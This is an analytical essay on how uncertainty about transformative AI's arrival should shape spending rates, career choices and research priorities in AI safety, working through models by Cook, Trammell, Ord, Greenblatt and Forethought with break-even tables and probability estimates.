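The exact percentages deserve little trust. The model has about 40 inputs, and Cook admitted that he sometimes spent only five minutes estimating one. When he varied nearly all of them at random, the best constant spending rate was 4–6% a year. If the rate could change once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year before then and 6% after. In another model, from *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?*, the best rate never exceeds 5%, even with an aggressive AGI forecast. In both models the best rate is higher when AGI is closer, but they differ in how much higher.

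A funder who followed the median forecast closely would also have to keep changing plans faster than grantees can hire and dismiss staff. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, experts grew sceptical of early dates in 2025, then in early 2026 many suddenly began predicting an imminent intelligence explosion.

Cook and Corlouer considered the treatment of outside research their model's biggest weakness. It counts only research that the funder pays for, although companies and universities might solve some of the problems anyway. It also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it leaves out the main aim of people who campaign for a pause.

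Their simpler second model comes closer to Ord's question. It separates things that grow, such as skills, people and trust, from things that quickly lose value, such as safety measures for current systems or favours from policymakers. If the median date is 2040 or 2050, the best plan initially converts at most about 3% of the growing stock into immediate help each year. If it is 2030, the share is 5–10%. This supports Ord's order when the date is distant, but favours starting direct work much earlier when it is close.

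In all these cases, spending peaks after the most likely arrival date for AGI. The reader who questioned the discount rate wondered whether such a strange result discredited the model. The result comes from assuming that a movement's capacity grows by 20–40% a year, faster than the chance of AGI falls after its peak. Cook and Corlouer also assumed that AGI has almost no chance of arriving in the first few years, and acknowledged that a higher chance in those years would justify more spending at the start.

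### A model of people and money

Sempere (2021), in *A Model of Patient Spending and Movement Building*, describes work with the economist Philip Trammell on a movement that has to allocate people as well as money. Members can do direct work, recruit others or *earn to give*, which means taking a well-paid job and donating the income. Without recruitment, membership shrinks as people leave or die. The model looks for the best long-run plan for a "patient" movement, defined by the condition:

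δ < r − γη

Here *r* is the return on savings, *γ* is the growth rate of labour productivity and *η* measures how quickly the benefits of direct work diminish. The discount rate, *δ*, includes any preference for helping people sooner, plus the yearly risk that value drift, confiscation or catastrophe will stop the movement from using its resources.

Under reasonable assumptions about recruitment, a patient movement eventually reaches a constant size, with a fixed share of members doing direct work. Its spending on recruitment and on direct work grows at different rates, so almost all the money eventually goes to the activity where money is better at replacing scarce labour. Even if that activity is recruitment, some members still do direct work.

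The model also suggests that earning to give should eventually disappear as a movement accumulates money. Trammell had previously argued that it was still highly valuable because the balance between money and people would fluctuate, and money might become scarce again. He and Sempere concluded that this argument was wrong, though they noted that earning to give might remain sensible for members who are unusually good at making money. Bankman-Fried's collapse a year later made money scarcer for a time, but that does not refute a claim about the very long run.

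The discount rate, *δ*, is the input that matters most for transformative AI. If savings return 6% a year, productivity grows by 3% a year and *η* is 1, a movement is patient only if *δ* is below 3%. If transformative AI would make the movement's savings useless, *δ* should include the yearly chance that it arrives. Assuming that chance is constant, a median arrival date 26 years away, as in the 2014 survey, adds 2.7 percentage points (ln 2 ÷ 26), which is just under the limit before counting any other risk. A median 12 years away adds 5.8 points, so the movement would no longer be patient and the long-run results would not apply to it.

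A boom in AI shares could change this, since a 9% return would raise the limit to 6%. Savings might also remain useful after transformative AI arrives. But a more basic gap for people working on AI risk is that the model assumes nothing they do can make a catastrophe less likely. Sempere and Trammell also left out research that makes later work more efficient, which is one of Ord's main reasons for doing some direct work early.

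## How much does an uncertain date take off the value of a slow plan?

The yearly chance that transformative AI arrives lowers the value of a slow career plan, just as it lowers the value of a movement's savings. On Ord's forecast, it reduces the value of a five-year plan by about a fifth and that of a ten-year plan by a little under half. For someone whose median date for transformative AI is five years away, it reduces the value of a ten-year plan by about three-quarters.

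### Why Ord wants a wide range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord says most people should stop arguing about whether timelines are short or long and respond to lasting disagreement among experts with a wide distribution of dates. Anyone who insists on a narrow range of years has to assume that equally capable people who disagree are almost certainly wrong, but in a dispute between equals the other side is closer to the truth about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence.

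Many forecasters give wide ranges. Ord cites a 2023 summary by Epoch AI in which every leading estimate had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide. In surveys of thousands of AI researchers in 2022 and 2023, the intervals for the combined forecasts ran from years to centuries. In 2023, Kokotajlo, Erdil and Ajeya Cotra estimated when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks a mix of the three would be a reasonable forecast.

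He adds that if a forecaster gives a median of four years, most people will hear "between three and five". When the predicted year passes without incident, they may dismiss the forecaster and everyone associated with the forecast.

Ord describes two mistakes that officials make when they hear that nobody knows the date. One is to choose whichever credible date they like best, like a mayor who hears of a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year and carries on as normal. The other is to wait for certainty, which will probably come only when it is too late for anything but crude emergency measures. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026), Ord says the mayor should prepare an evacuation plan in case the volcano erupts within a year, and also start building earthworks to divert the lava in case the town has ten years.

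Ord wants governments, academics and civil society to do more to prepare for early arrival, when the world would be least ready. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk are betting on an early date rather than hedging, though he admits he can't see everything they do. AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt agrees with much of this but replies that most people should still focus on early arrival, because he thinks their work would make more difference in that case.

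### What may have changed by 2035

Ord expects that if transformative AI arrives in 2028, the United States will have the same president as now and the world will have much the same leading companies and technologies. By 2035, Americans will have held two more presidential elections. The core technology may also be different, since the transformer did not exist nine years before Ord wrote. A financial crash may have removed today's leading AI companies.

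Other changes could alter which policies are possible. American export controls may have backfired by giving China 13 years and a strong motive to build its own chip industry. China may have invaded Taiwan, which would cut the West off from its largest source of chips. Unemployment may be above 10%, and voters may have strong feelings about AI. People who warned of catastrophe may have lost influence because so many years have passed without one.

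Ord concludes that people should be more open to ideas that wouldn't work today and less keen on plans that depend on current details. They should also be slower to compromise their values to please whoever now runs a government or company. In the interview with Wiblin, he says that starting a European alternative to the American AI companies would be pointless if transformative AI is two years away, but could be the most important project of all if it is ten years away.

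His examples of work that needs years to pay off include:

- founding a field, an organisation or a movement
- writing a book or doing foundational research
- completing a doctorate or making a major career change
- rising through a government or a large organisation
- training promising students in AI safety or governance

Ord hesitated before writing *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he thought AGI might be too close. Many people now working on the largest risks tell him the book inspired them. After it came out, he assumed there was no time for another book, but he now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

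### The break-even rule

Ord gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within the five years a book needs to have its effect, so a new book keeps 80% of the value it would have if he were sure of having that time. He accepts a one-in-five chance of regretting writing it. As he points out in the interview with Wiblin, feeling like a "chump" afterwards doesn't show that the decision was wrong when he made it.

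Lawsen used the same reasoning for doctorates, and it works for any slow plan. Suppose the plan is worth *M* times as much as the best fast one if it is in time, and nothing if it is late. It is the better choice when:

M > 1 / (chance of being in time)

To be the better choice, a book with an 80% chance of being in time must be worth more than 1.25 times as much as the fast alternative. At 50%, it must be worth more than twice as much. *M* has to be an average over everyone who tries the plan, including those who fail.

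To apply the rule to other plans, a person needs a forecast for each year. The simplest assumption is that the chance of arrival is the same every year, given that transformative AI hasn't arrived yet. Then:

chance of being in time = 0.5^(payoff lag / years until the median date)

The table shows how valuable the slow plan must be, as a multiple of the fast plan's value. Ord's own median date for transformative AI is about 12 years away.

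| Payoff lag | Median 3 years away | Median 5 years away | Median 12 years away | Median 24 years away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 5 years | 3.2 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 10 years | 10 | 4.0 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 15 years | 32 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

When the median is 12 years away or more, the date rarely determines which plan is best, because a factor of 1.8 is small compared with how much one person's options differ in value. When the median is three years away, a ten-year plan has to be worth ten times as much, and few plausibly are.

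Ord told Wiblin that a five-year project might lose 20% or even 50% of its value, but that this loss is easily outweighed if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. That is true, but it doesn't show how many projects have such an advantage.

Ord's more careful guess is that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it will still be the best about half the time after allowing for AI timelines. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than the second best. On his own forecast, the break-even figures for such plans are only about 1.25 to 1.8, so an advantage of several times would nearly always be enough. He lowers his estimate to half because he also thinks direct work on AI safety and governance is worth more now, while it is neglected. If that doubles the value of the fast option, the break-even figures rise to 2.5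 to 3.6. He has no data on how people's options compare, so "half" is only a rough impression.

### Real forecasts do not have a constant risk

Most forecasters think the yearly chance of transformative AI arriving will rise for a while and then fall. If it has not arrived by the mid-2030s, companies may have run out of ways to expand computing power quickly, and current methods may have proved insufficient. Ord's 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years, so he thinks there is a 10% chance that the wait will exceed a century. With a constant yearly chance and the same median, that probability would be 0.3%.

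Ord breaks down Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast by presidential term, which lets us compare a real distribution with the simple formula. Kokotajlo gave a 28% chance that AI at least as good as top experts would arrive by the end of the current term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after that and 24% later. His median was about four years away.

| Plan pays off by | Chance of being in time | Break-even M | Break-even M if risk were constant |
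|---|---|---|---|
| January 2029 | 72% | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| January 2033 | 37% | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| January 2037 | 24% | 4.2 | 6.5 |

These numbers imply a yearly risk of about 11% until January 2029, 15% during the next term and 10% during the one after. A plan that matures in 2033 instead of 2029 must therefore be almost twice as valuable to make up for the delay. Waiting from 2033 to 2037 requires the value to rise by a further factor of only 1.5, because the yearly risk is lower in that term.

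The AI Futures Project's November forecast gives a 35–65% chance of reaching a similar threshold before 2028. On that forecast, even a plan that matures at the start of 2028 must be worth 1.5 to 2.9 times as much as something that works immediately to match its expected value.

Planning for a wide range of dates makes slow plans look better to people who expect transformative AI soon and worse to people who expect it late. Someone who was sure it would come in 2030 would see no value in a plan that matures in 2037, but under Kokotajlo's wider range that plan has a 24% chance of being in time. Someone who was sure of 2038 would expect a five-year plan to be in time, but Ord's wider range lowers that chance to 80%.

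### Sprint or invest?

In a 2026 essay, a first-year university student used made-up numbers to compare two plans for the next few years. The student could *sprint*, learning machine learning full time and trying to contribute to alignment research immediately, or *invest*, staying at university to learn the fundamentals and perhaps do some field-building.

| Choice | Impact if timelines are short | Impact if timelines are medium | Average at equal odds |
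|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | 5 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Invest | 0 | 50 | 25 |

Investing wins easily at equal odds. To find out when sprinting becomes better, let *q* be the chance of short timelines. The two choices are equal when:

5q + 2(1 − q) = 50(1 − q)

This gives *q* = 48/53, or about 91%. The student argued that nobody should be that confident about something so uncertain, and that investing was therefore the better choice.

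The result depends almost entirely on the figure of 50, which implies that a person who invests achieves 25 times as much as one who sprints. The essay gives no evidence for such a large gap. If the figure is 10 instead, the investor still achieves five times as much, but the threshold falls to 62%.

| Impact of investing if timelines are medium | Chance of short timelines above which sprinting wins |
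|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 5 | 38% |

Which plan is better depends on how much investing yields if timelines are long, and that number is invented. Suppose the student puts the chance of short timelines at 80%. If investing yields 50 units when timelines are long, it gives an average of 10 units and sprinting gives 4.4. If it yields only 10, its average falls to 2 and sprinting is more than twice as good.

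The student's value of 2 for sprinting when timelines are medium is also doubtful, because people learn from research jobs and an early start might lead to a better job. The student assumed that sprinting would use up savings and energy without building deep foundations. If sprinting is instead worth 5 in either case, and investing is worth 10 when timelines are medium, the threshold is 50%.

The student told readers to put in their own numbers. Readers will usually find *q* easier to estimate than the payoffs, since published forecasts at least give a range. To estimate the payoffs, they could ask people who took each route five years ago what they have achieved since, and try to include people who gave up.

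### Plans that pay off gradually or keep some value

The break-even rule assumes that a slow plan produces all its benefits on the last day, but few plans do. A doctoral student may publish useful work in the second year, as Lawsen pointed out, and a rising official has some influence in every post. With a median of 12 years until transformative AI, a ten-year plan would lose 24% of its expected benefits if they came evenly over the ten years, compared with 44% if they all came at the end.

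Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, a 2026 article in a newsletter from Coefficient Giving, considers a student deciding whether to take a two-year master's degree in public policy. The student would enrol in January 2027 and, after graduating, be 40% more effective each year until the end of 2036, when the benefit would end. If the deadline is certain to fall at the end of 2033, the two options tie, because five years of work at 1.4 times the effectiveness equals seven years of ordinary work. When the article uses a probability distribution over deadlines instead, the degree comes out slightly ahead.

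The same article argues that late plans can still be valuable, because what matters is when the most important decisions will be made, and many of these may come after AI passes a given threshold. Multiplier reports that Greenblatt expects full automation of AI R&D by March 2031 with 50% probability, yet puts about 60% of the importance of decisions after 2032. He puts 15% before 2029, 45% between 2029 and 2036, and the rest later. Up to 2036, starting work immediately would therefore score 60 (15 + 45) and taking the degree would score 63 (45 × 1.4). The article then gives the early years extra weight because it expects work to have more leverage in them, and the degree ends up scoring lower than starting immediately.

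The length of the period after AGI depends partly on how fast AI can take over senior jobs. Wiblin reports Ord's view that even a superintelligent system might at first resemble a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience and relationships needed to run a large company. Ord thinks this gap could last from six months to 20 years, depending on the job. An experienced negotiator might still be useful during that time, but a researcher who planned to prevent an AI takeover would be too late if one had already happened.

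Different plans can also have different deadlines. One reader of Ord's essay found it plausible that AI would double the rate of technological progress and put half of people permanently out of work years before it could take over the world. Another replied that so much automated labour would speed up the thinking behind AI research more than a hundredfold, so superhuman AI would soon follow. If the first reader is right, a plan to protect workers has a much earlier deadline than a plan to prevent takeover.

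The rule also treats the fast option as a single project that has its full effect immediately. Someone who rejects a ten-year plan will probably do a series of quick projects instead, and transformative AI could cut that series short too. The fair comparison is between the slow plan and everything the person would otherwise do in those ten years.

Some corrections lower the slow plan's value. A plan may finish in time and still fail because the world has changed, for example if an official spends ten years gaining influence in an agency that no longer matters. The table applies each correction separately to a ten-year plan, again with a constant yearly risk. The 30% figures are illustrative.

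| Assumption | Break-even M, median 12 years away | Break-even M, median 5 years away |
|---|---|---|
| All benefits come at the end and none if late | 1.8 | 4.0 |
| Benefits come evenly over the ten years | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| A late plan keeps 30% of its value | 1.4 | 2.1 |
| The alternative is ten years of quick projects | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| A 30% chance that the world has made the plan irrelevant | 2.5 | 5.7 |

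The corrections matter most for people who expect AI soon. If the median is five years away, a ten-year plan that looked hopeless at 4 may be reasonable at about 2, as long as it produces something useful along the way. The correction in the second row doesn't apply to a plan that depends on one distant event, such as appointment to a particular post.

### Does disagreement require a wide forecast?

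Ord suggests mixing several forecasters' curves, which statisticians call a *linear pool*. It averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) shows that if each forecaster's range is about right, the combined range is too wide. Its example is expert opinion on how much greenhouse gases will warm the climate.

Suppose one forecaster has studied the supply of chips and another has studied how well AI does research. Someone who knew everything both of them know could usually give a narrower range of dates than either. Averaging their forecasts gives a wider range instead, because it keeps the uncertainty in each forecast and adds the difference between them.

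The error also grows with disagreement among the forecasts. According to *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024), a pool of well-calibrated forecasts is underconfident by twice the expected disagreement among them. If AI forecasters were well calibrated, Ord's method would therefore exaggerate the uncertainty most when they disagreed most. The paper also finds that disagreement improves the pool's score, other things being equal, so a pool can be too wide and still be worth using.

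Another way to combine forecasts is to average the dates at which the experts reach each level of probability. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, says this can give a narrower and better-calibrated result. A third way is to average the logarithms of the odds. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) explains that this gives more weight to an expert who considers something very unlikely.

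Suppose one forecaster has a median 4 years away and another has a median 24 years away, each with a constant yearly risk. For a ten-year plan, the three methods give:

| Method | Chance of being in time | Break-even M |
|---|---|---|
| Average the probabilities | 46% | 2.2 |
| Average the log-odds of being in time | 44% | 2.2 |
| Average the dates | 61% | 1.6 |

The choice of method matters here, but less than the uncertainty about *M*, which can easily vary by a factor of five.

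There is also a good reply in Ord's favour, because *Forecast combinations* (2022) cites work showing that averaging probabilities can improve calibration when the individual experts are overconfident. AI forecasters may well be overconfident, since the speed-up that METR estimated at Anthropic surprised even the AI Futures Project, and forecasters whose ranges are wide enough should rarely be so surprised. If they are all overconfident in the same direction, perhaps because they read each other's work, even the average may be too narrow.

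Nobody has a long record of predicting events like this one, so an outsider can't tell whose narrow range to trust. That is a better reason for a wide forecast than disagreement alone, which doesn't prove that one is needed. Someone with better evidence, such as an Anthropic employee who has seen what the company redacted from METR's report, could reasonably use a narrower range than Ord's.

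## In which futures does effort achieve the most?

A forecast shows how likely each arrival date is, but not how much leverage people would have if that date were right. Someone who gives early arrival only a 30% chance should still prepare for it first if her work would help three times as much then, because 0.3 × 3 is more than 0.7 × 1. Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, observes that people have paid far more attention to which dates are likely than to which allow more impact.

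Ryan Greenblatt argues that effort has the most leverage in futures where transformative AI arrives early. Researchers at Forethought think the answer depends on a person's goal and on whether they contribute labour or money.

### Greenblatt's case for early dates

Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Ord's *Broad Timelines* in March 2026. He agreed that forecasts should cover a wide range of dates, but he wanted most people, or at least most of the skilled labour, to focus on early arrival. He estimated about a 25% chance of full automation of AI R&D within two and a half years and 50% within five. He said that deferring to other experts would make his median somewhat later but also raise his probability for very early dates.

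He thinks early arrival dates for AI are neglected, because fewer people will have had time to work on the problem by then. In a separate online discussion, one participant guessed that each decade of delay makes work about a tenth as valuable, combining a twentyfold loss from the growing number of other workers with a doubling in the problem's tractability. Another participant thought the total loss was a factor of three to five.

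It is less clear which dates people are neglecting now. Ord thinks those who work on AI risk already bet heavily on early arrival. A reader of his essay replied that almost no research on problems other than alignment covers how to solve them if AI comes soon. A reader of Forethought's work complained instead that the community gives too little attention to medium and long timelines. Alignment researchers may be concentrating on early dates while people who study other problems assume they have longer. But Greenblatt's argument also concerns future labour, and people can still prepare for arrival in 2040 during the 2030s, when it will be too late to prepare for arrival in 2028.

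Early dates are also easier to plan for. Someone preparing for 2028 has a good idea of which companies will lead, how they will train their models and who will be in government. An evaluator can try out a test on systems much like those it will be used on. Plans for 2040 must cover many more possibilities, so a larger share of the work will turn out to be irrelevant.

Greenblatt adds that people reason better about events that feel close, which he expects to protect them from some biases. He gives no evidence for this, and fear of a close deadline could just as easily make people careless.

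He also expects work aimed at early arrival to be more useful if AI comes late than work aimed at late arrival would be if AI comes early. A 2023 essay comparing short and long timelines gives examples. Research on interpretability, domestic regulation of AI and better governance inside AI companies would help in either case. Teaching undergraduates, starting a political career in local office or becoming a citizen of a country that matters more for AI would achieve little if AI arrived within a few years. The essay's counterexample is safety research based on today's methods, which could become useless if companies switched to a very different design.

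The history of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives this claim some support. Reward hacking is still a central problem ten years later, though most of the early methods for preventing side effects fell out of use when the field moved to language models.

Acting on short timelines can also do lasting harm. One reader objected that people at Anthropic and elsewhere had used the prospect of advanced AI arriving soon to justify building it themselves, which sped up its development. Greenblatt did not claim that there was no harm. He wanted people who focus on early dates to keep checking how their work would turn out if AI came later.

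### When does higher risk mean more leverage?

Greenblatt thinks that transformative AI is more dangerous if it arrives early, and that more dangerous situations usually offer more leverage. The second claim is true only up to a point. If there is almost no danger, there is little to prevent, but if catastrophe is almost certain, a modest contribution will probably fail.

A participant in another discussion suggested weighting each date by its probability and by:

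leverage = risk × (1 − risk)

Here, risk is the chance of catastrophe if AI arrives on that date. The formula assumes that a piece of work improves the *odds* of avoiding catastrophe by the same small percentage whatever the starting risk. Leverage is therefore highest when the risk is 50%, because a 1% improvement in the odds lowers a 50% risk by about 0.25 percentage points, but a 10% or 90% risk by only about 0.09.

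| Risk if AI arrives early | Risk if AI arrives late | Leverage early ÷ leverage late |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 10% | 2.3 |
| 50% | 20% | 1.6 |
| 80% | 50% | 0.6 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.2 |

Two people can therefore agree that early arrival is more dangerous and still disagree about which dates to plan for. Someone whose views match the top row should lean towards early dates, while someone whose views match the bottom row should lean towards late ones unless the early date is at least five times as likely.

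For the pessimist in the bottom row, delaying AI is even more attractive. Turning an early arrival into a late one would lower the risk by 35 percentage points, far more than one research project could. The reader who criticised Ord's account of the field similarly argued that people were doing too much alignment research and too little to lengthen timelines. The case for delay assumes that a campaign for it has a reasonable chance of success.

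### Why the nearest deadline may deserve most of today's effort

The 2023 essay also argues that people who split their time in proportion to the probabilities will prepare too little for early arrival. In its example, 500 people are the only ones working on the problem. They start in 2023 and think AI will arrive in either 2033 or 2043, with equal probability.

If 500 people divide their time equally for the first decade between preparing for AI in 2033 and preparing for it in 2043, they do 2,500 person-years of work for each date. If AI has not arrived by 2033, all 500 then spend another decade preparing for 2043. That date ends up with 7,500 person-years, three times as much as 2033. To give both dates 5,000, they must spend the whole first decade on 2033.

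Equal totals are the best plan here only because of diminishing returns. The 2,500th person-year for one date does more good than the 7,500th for the other, so moving effort to the neglected date helps.

The same reasoning works for other probabilities. If each doubling of effort adds the same benefit, the share of the first decade's work aimed at 2033 should be twice the probability of arrival then. A 25% chance of early arrival would justify aiming half the work at 2033, and a chance of 50% or more would justify aiming all of it there. If the group will have twice as many people in the second decade, a one-in-three chance is enough to justify aiming all of the first decade's work at 2033.

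The example assumes that any work for 2043 can wait until 2033. This is often false, as Ord's list of slow projects shows, and the essay itself mentions international agreements and the equipment needed to monitor large training runs. The example also assumes that work for one date is useless for the other, which makes the choice look starker than it usually is.

The essay concluded that the arguments for focusing on short timelines were moderately stronger, though some people who read drafts disagreed. The main exception was for young and inexperienced people, who have fewer ways to help soon. Even experienced people might be unable to do much in the very shortest scenarios. If a company were a year from transformative AI and expected reckless rivals to follow within weeks, only people in senior posts in companies and governments, and their advisers, could easily affect what happened.

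### Preventing takeover and improving what follows

Two months before Greenblatt's reply, Mia Taylor and William MacAskill of Forethought questioned the common view that effort achieves the most if transformative AI arrives early. They agreed that early-arrival scenarios are more neglected and probably more dangerous. But they argued that the value of preventing a takeover depends on how good the resulting future would be, which may in turn depend on when AI arrives.

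Let *P* be the chance of avoiding an AI takeover, and *V* the value of the future if people do avoid one. On Taylor and MacAskill's scale, a future after takeover is worth 0 and the best achievable future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then *P* × *V*, and a small improvement can come from either part:

gain from lowering takeover risk = (increase in *P*) × *V*

gain from improving the future = *P* × (increase in *V*)

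Suppose the chance of avoiding AI takeover, *P*, is 60%, and the value of the future if we avoid it, *V*, is 0.2. Lowering takeover risk by one percentage point then adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.002, to expected value. Raising *V* by 0.01, perhaps by making it harder for a small group to seize power with AI, adds 0.6 × 0.01, or 0.006. Raising *V* would be worthless if people were sure to lose control, because *P* would be 0. If a narrow escape from takeover were certain to lead to a permanent tyranny worth nothing, preventing takeover would be worthless too.

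Taylor and MacAskill think *P* is probably higher if AI arrives later, because the safety field will have grown and scientists will know more. They also expect AI to improve more slowly after AI research is automated if that happens late, because hard or expensive advances would both delay automation and slow the progress after it. Slower progress would help people use weaker, trusted AI systems to monitor stronger, untrusted ones.

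Taylor and MacAskill think the total risk is probably lower later on, but there is a good argument against this. Today's models learn from human writing, which gives them a detailed understanding of what people value. A later design might learn mainly by trying to win, like a program that plays strategy games, and could be much harder to make safe.

### Estimates for 2027, 2035 and 2045

Forethought's estimates compare futures in which AI companies fully automate AI R&D by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. In the 2027 case, the leading companies are probably today's American ones, and most governments and industries have barely adopted AI. By 2035, people will have had a decade to get used to systems at least as capable as today's, and China may lead. By 2045, Taylor and MacAskill think China and the United States are about equally likely to be ahead.

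Each author estimated *V* by multiplying four probabilities. Every probability in the table is conditional on people having avoided an AI takeover and passed the tests in the rows above.

| Chance of | Taylor: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
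| Enough power for people with good enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| **Product** (*V*) | **0.210** | **0.275** | **0.157** | **0.044** | **0.068** | **0.042** |

Extreme concentration of power means fewer than 20 people control nearly all the world's resources. "Good enough" values are ones that would lead to an excellent future after careful reflection. That reflection could fail if people fixed their values too early or AI-generated propaganda corrupted those values. Bargaining could fail if groups with different values made threats instead of reaching mutually beneficial agreements.

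Taylor shows part of the reasoning behind the top row. For 2027, she gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage over every rival and the United States 85%. She puts the risk of extreme concentration at about 50% if China gains that advantage and 22% if the United States does. Together, these estimates imply a total risk of about 24%, which matches her 76% chance of avoiding it. She thinks the risk if the United States gains the advantage falls to 7% by 2045, but by then she gives China a 50% chance of gaining it.

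The products above include a correction to Taylor's 2045 estimate. Taylor and MacAskill print 0.14, but her four factors multiply to about 0.157, which lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to 1.75. MacAskill's 2045 factors multiply to 0.042 instead of the printed 0.043, which raises his ratio from 1.58 to 1.62. 2035 is still highest on both authors' estimates. With unrounded figures, the future after a 2035 arrival is worth 31% more than after a 2027 arrival on Taylor's estimates, and 56% more on MacAskill's.

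Taylor and MacAskill reach similar ratios for different reasons. Most of Taylor's gap between 2035 and 2045 comes from the bottom row, where her estimate falls from 55% to 40%. MacAskill's estimate in that row hardly changes, and most of his gap comes from the row on people's values. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, especially since they discussed the subject with each other.

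Neither author has much confidence in the numbers. Taylor calls several of hers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill says he is particularly unsure about reflection. Before the exercise, both thought later arrival would probably lead to a better future. They now say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have ranked 2027 first.

Much of the case against 2045 depends on the belief that a Chinese lead would be worse for the world. MacAskill mentions one reason to doubt this, which he credits to Taylor. If advanced AI made propaganda overwhelmingly persuasive, a state that controlled information might protect its people better than an open society could. He still thinks an open society is more likely to let the best ideas win.

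### What the estimates imply for workers and funders

A researcher who could lower takeover risk by 1 percentage point in the 2035 case would need to lower it by about 1.3 to 1.6 points in the 2027 case to do as much good. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well be able to achieve this larger reduction, and that they should focus on the earlier date.

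A rough calculation supports that conclusion. Suppose the total work on AI safety grows by 20% a year, and the value of one more unit is inversely proportional to that total. After eight more years, the total would be 4.3 times as large (1.2⁸), so a unit of work would lower risk 4.3 times as much in the 2027 case. That outweighs the later case's advantage of a future worth up to 56% more. Growth of 6% a year would be enough to balance the two. The calculation assumes that the work can be finished and used by 2027, and that it would be equally relevant to both dates.

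Funders often can't meet the first of those conditions. Tens of billions of dollars would be hard to spend well in two years, because new organisations need time to hire and train people. Taylor and MacAskill therefore advise funders who want to prevent takeover to plan towards 2035. Grantees would have time to expand by then, and donors might be able to pay for AI workers as well as human ones.

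They also expect the community's resources to keep growing. In *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, a version of the same work with fuller footnotes, they report that money committed to effective altruism grew by 24% a year from 2015 to 2021, excluding Sam Bankman-Fried's fortune. The totals they give imply about 20% a year, while Cook and Corlouer's figures implied only 6–7%. The difference matters to a funder deciding whether to wait, because in eight years money grows to 4.3 times its original size at 20% but only 1.7 times at 7%.

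Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that people trying to improve futures without takeover prepare for dates closer to 2045. They think takeover is less likely then, so improvements to *V* are more likely to matter. They don't know whether such improvements will be easier to make. More research may reveal better opportunities, but people in AI safety may have less influence. Many now work at or with the leading American companies. They would probably find it harder to reach decision-makers in a government project, and harder still if the leading project were in China.

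The higher chance of avoiding takeover gives only a limited reason to wait, since *P* cannot exceed 100%. If someone puts the chance of avoiding takeover at 70% in the 2027 case, this factor can make a later date at most 1.43 times as good (1/0.7), and losing just over 30% of their influence would outweigh that advantage. The advantage could be fivefold only for someone who thinks early takeover is very likely, say 80%.

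Greenblatt said he had the most sympathy for this kind of objection. The objection would undermine his advice if much of the community's work should go towards improving the future and that work had more leverage in later scenarios. He believed neither claim at the time but was very unsure about both.

The low absolute numbers in the table are relevant to the first claim. MacAskill's 0.068 for 2035 leaves room for the future to become almost 15 times as good, while Taylor's 0.275 leaves room for it to become less than four times as good. If *P* is 80%, raising *V* by a quarter would do as much good as eliminating the remaining risk of takeover. This explains why MacAskill puts so much emphasis on problems other than takeover, though it doesn't show that anyone knows how to raise *V* by that much.

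### Weighting dates by the decisions made in them

Multiplier's *Timelines to what*, published in June 2026 by a writer who posts as tlevin, offers a way to apply these arguments to a career. The writer starts from Greenblatt's estimate of how the importance of decisions about AI is spread over time, adjusts the weight on each period for leverage, and calls the result a DIAL distribution ("decision importance, adjusted for leverage").

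The writer triples the weight on the years before 2029, leaves the weight on 2029 to 2036 unchanged, and divides the weight on later years by three. The last column shows the results rescaled to add up to 100%.

| Period | Share of decision importance | Leverage multiplier | Adjusted share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
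| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

For the article's master's student, who gives up 2027 and 2028 to be 40% more effective until the end of 2036, let *L* be the weight on the lost years and *W* the weight on 2029 to 2036. Starting work immediately is worth *L* + *W*, and taking the degree is worth 1.4 × *W*. The degree is therefore better when:

*L* < 0.4 × *W*

Based on importance alone, *L* is 15, below the threshold of 18 (0.4 × 45), so the degree came out slightly ahead before any adjustment for leverage. Moving just over two points of importance from the later years to the earlier ones would reverse the result. The AI Futures Project's November forecast, which puts automated researchers in 2027, could easily justify a shift of that size.

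The threefold multiplier raises *L* to 45, so the degree is clearly the worse choice. The same is true for any multiplier above 1.2 (18/15). The next table shows how much more effective the degree must make the student to be worthwhile.

| Leverage multiplier before 2029 | Required gain in effectiveness |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 1.2 | 40% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 100% |
| 5 | 167% |

The multiplier rests on weak evidence. Coefficient Giving surveyed its own staff or contacts internally in 2024, and the writer "crudely" adapted the median answers to a slightly different question. The writer admits the figures may be completely wrong, but thinks the arguments for a larger gap are about as good as those for a smaller one.

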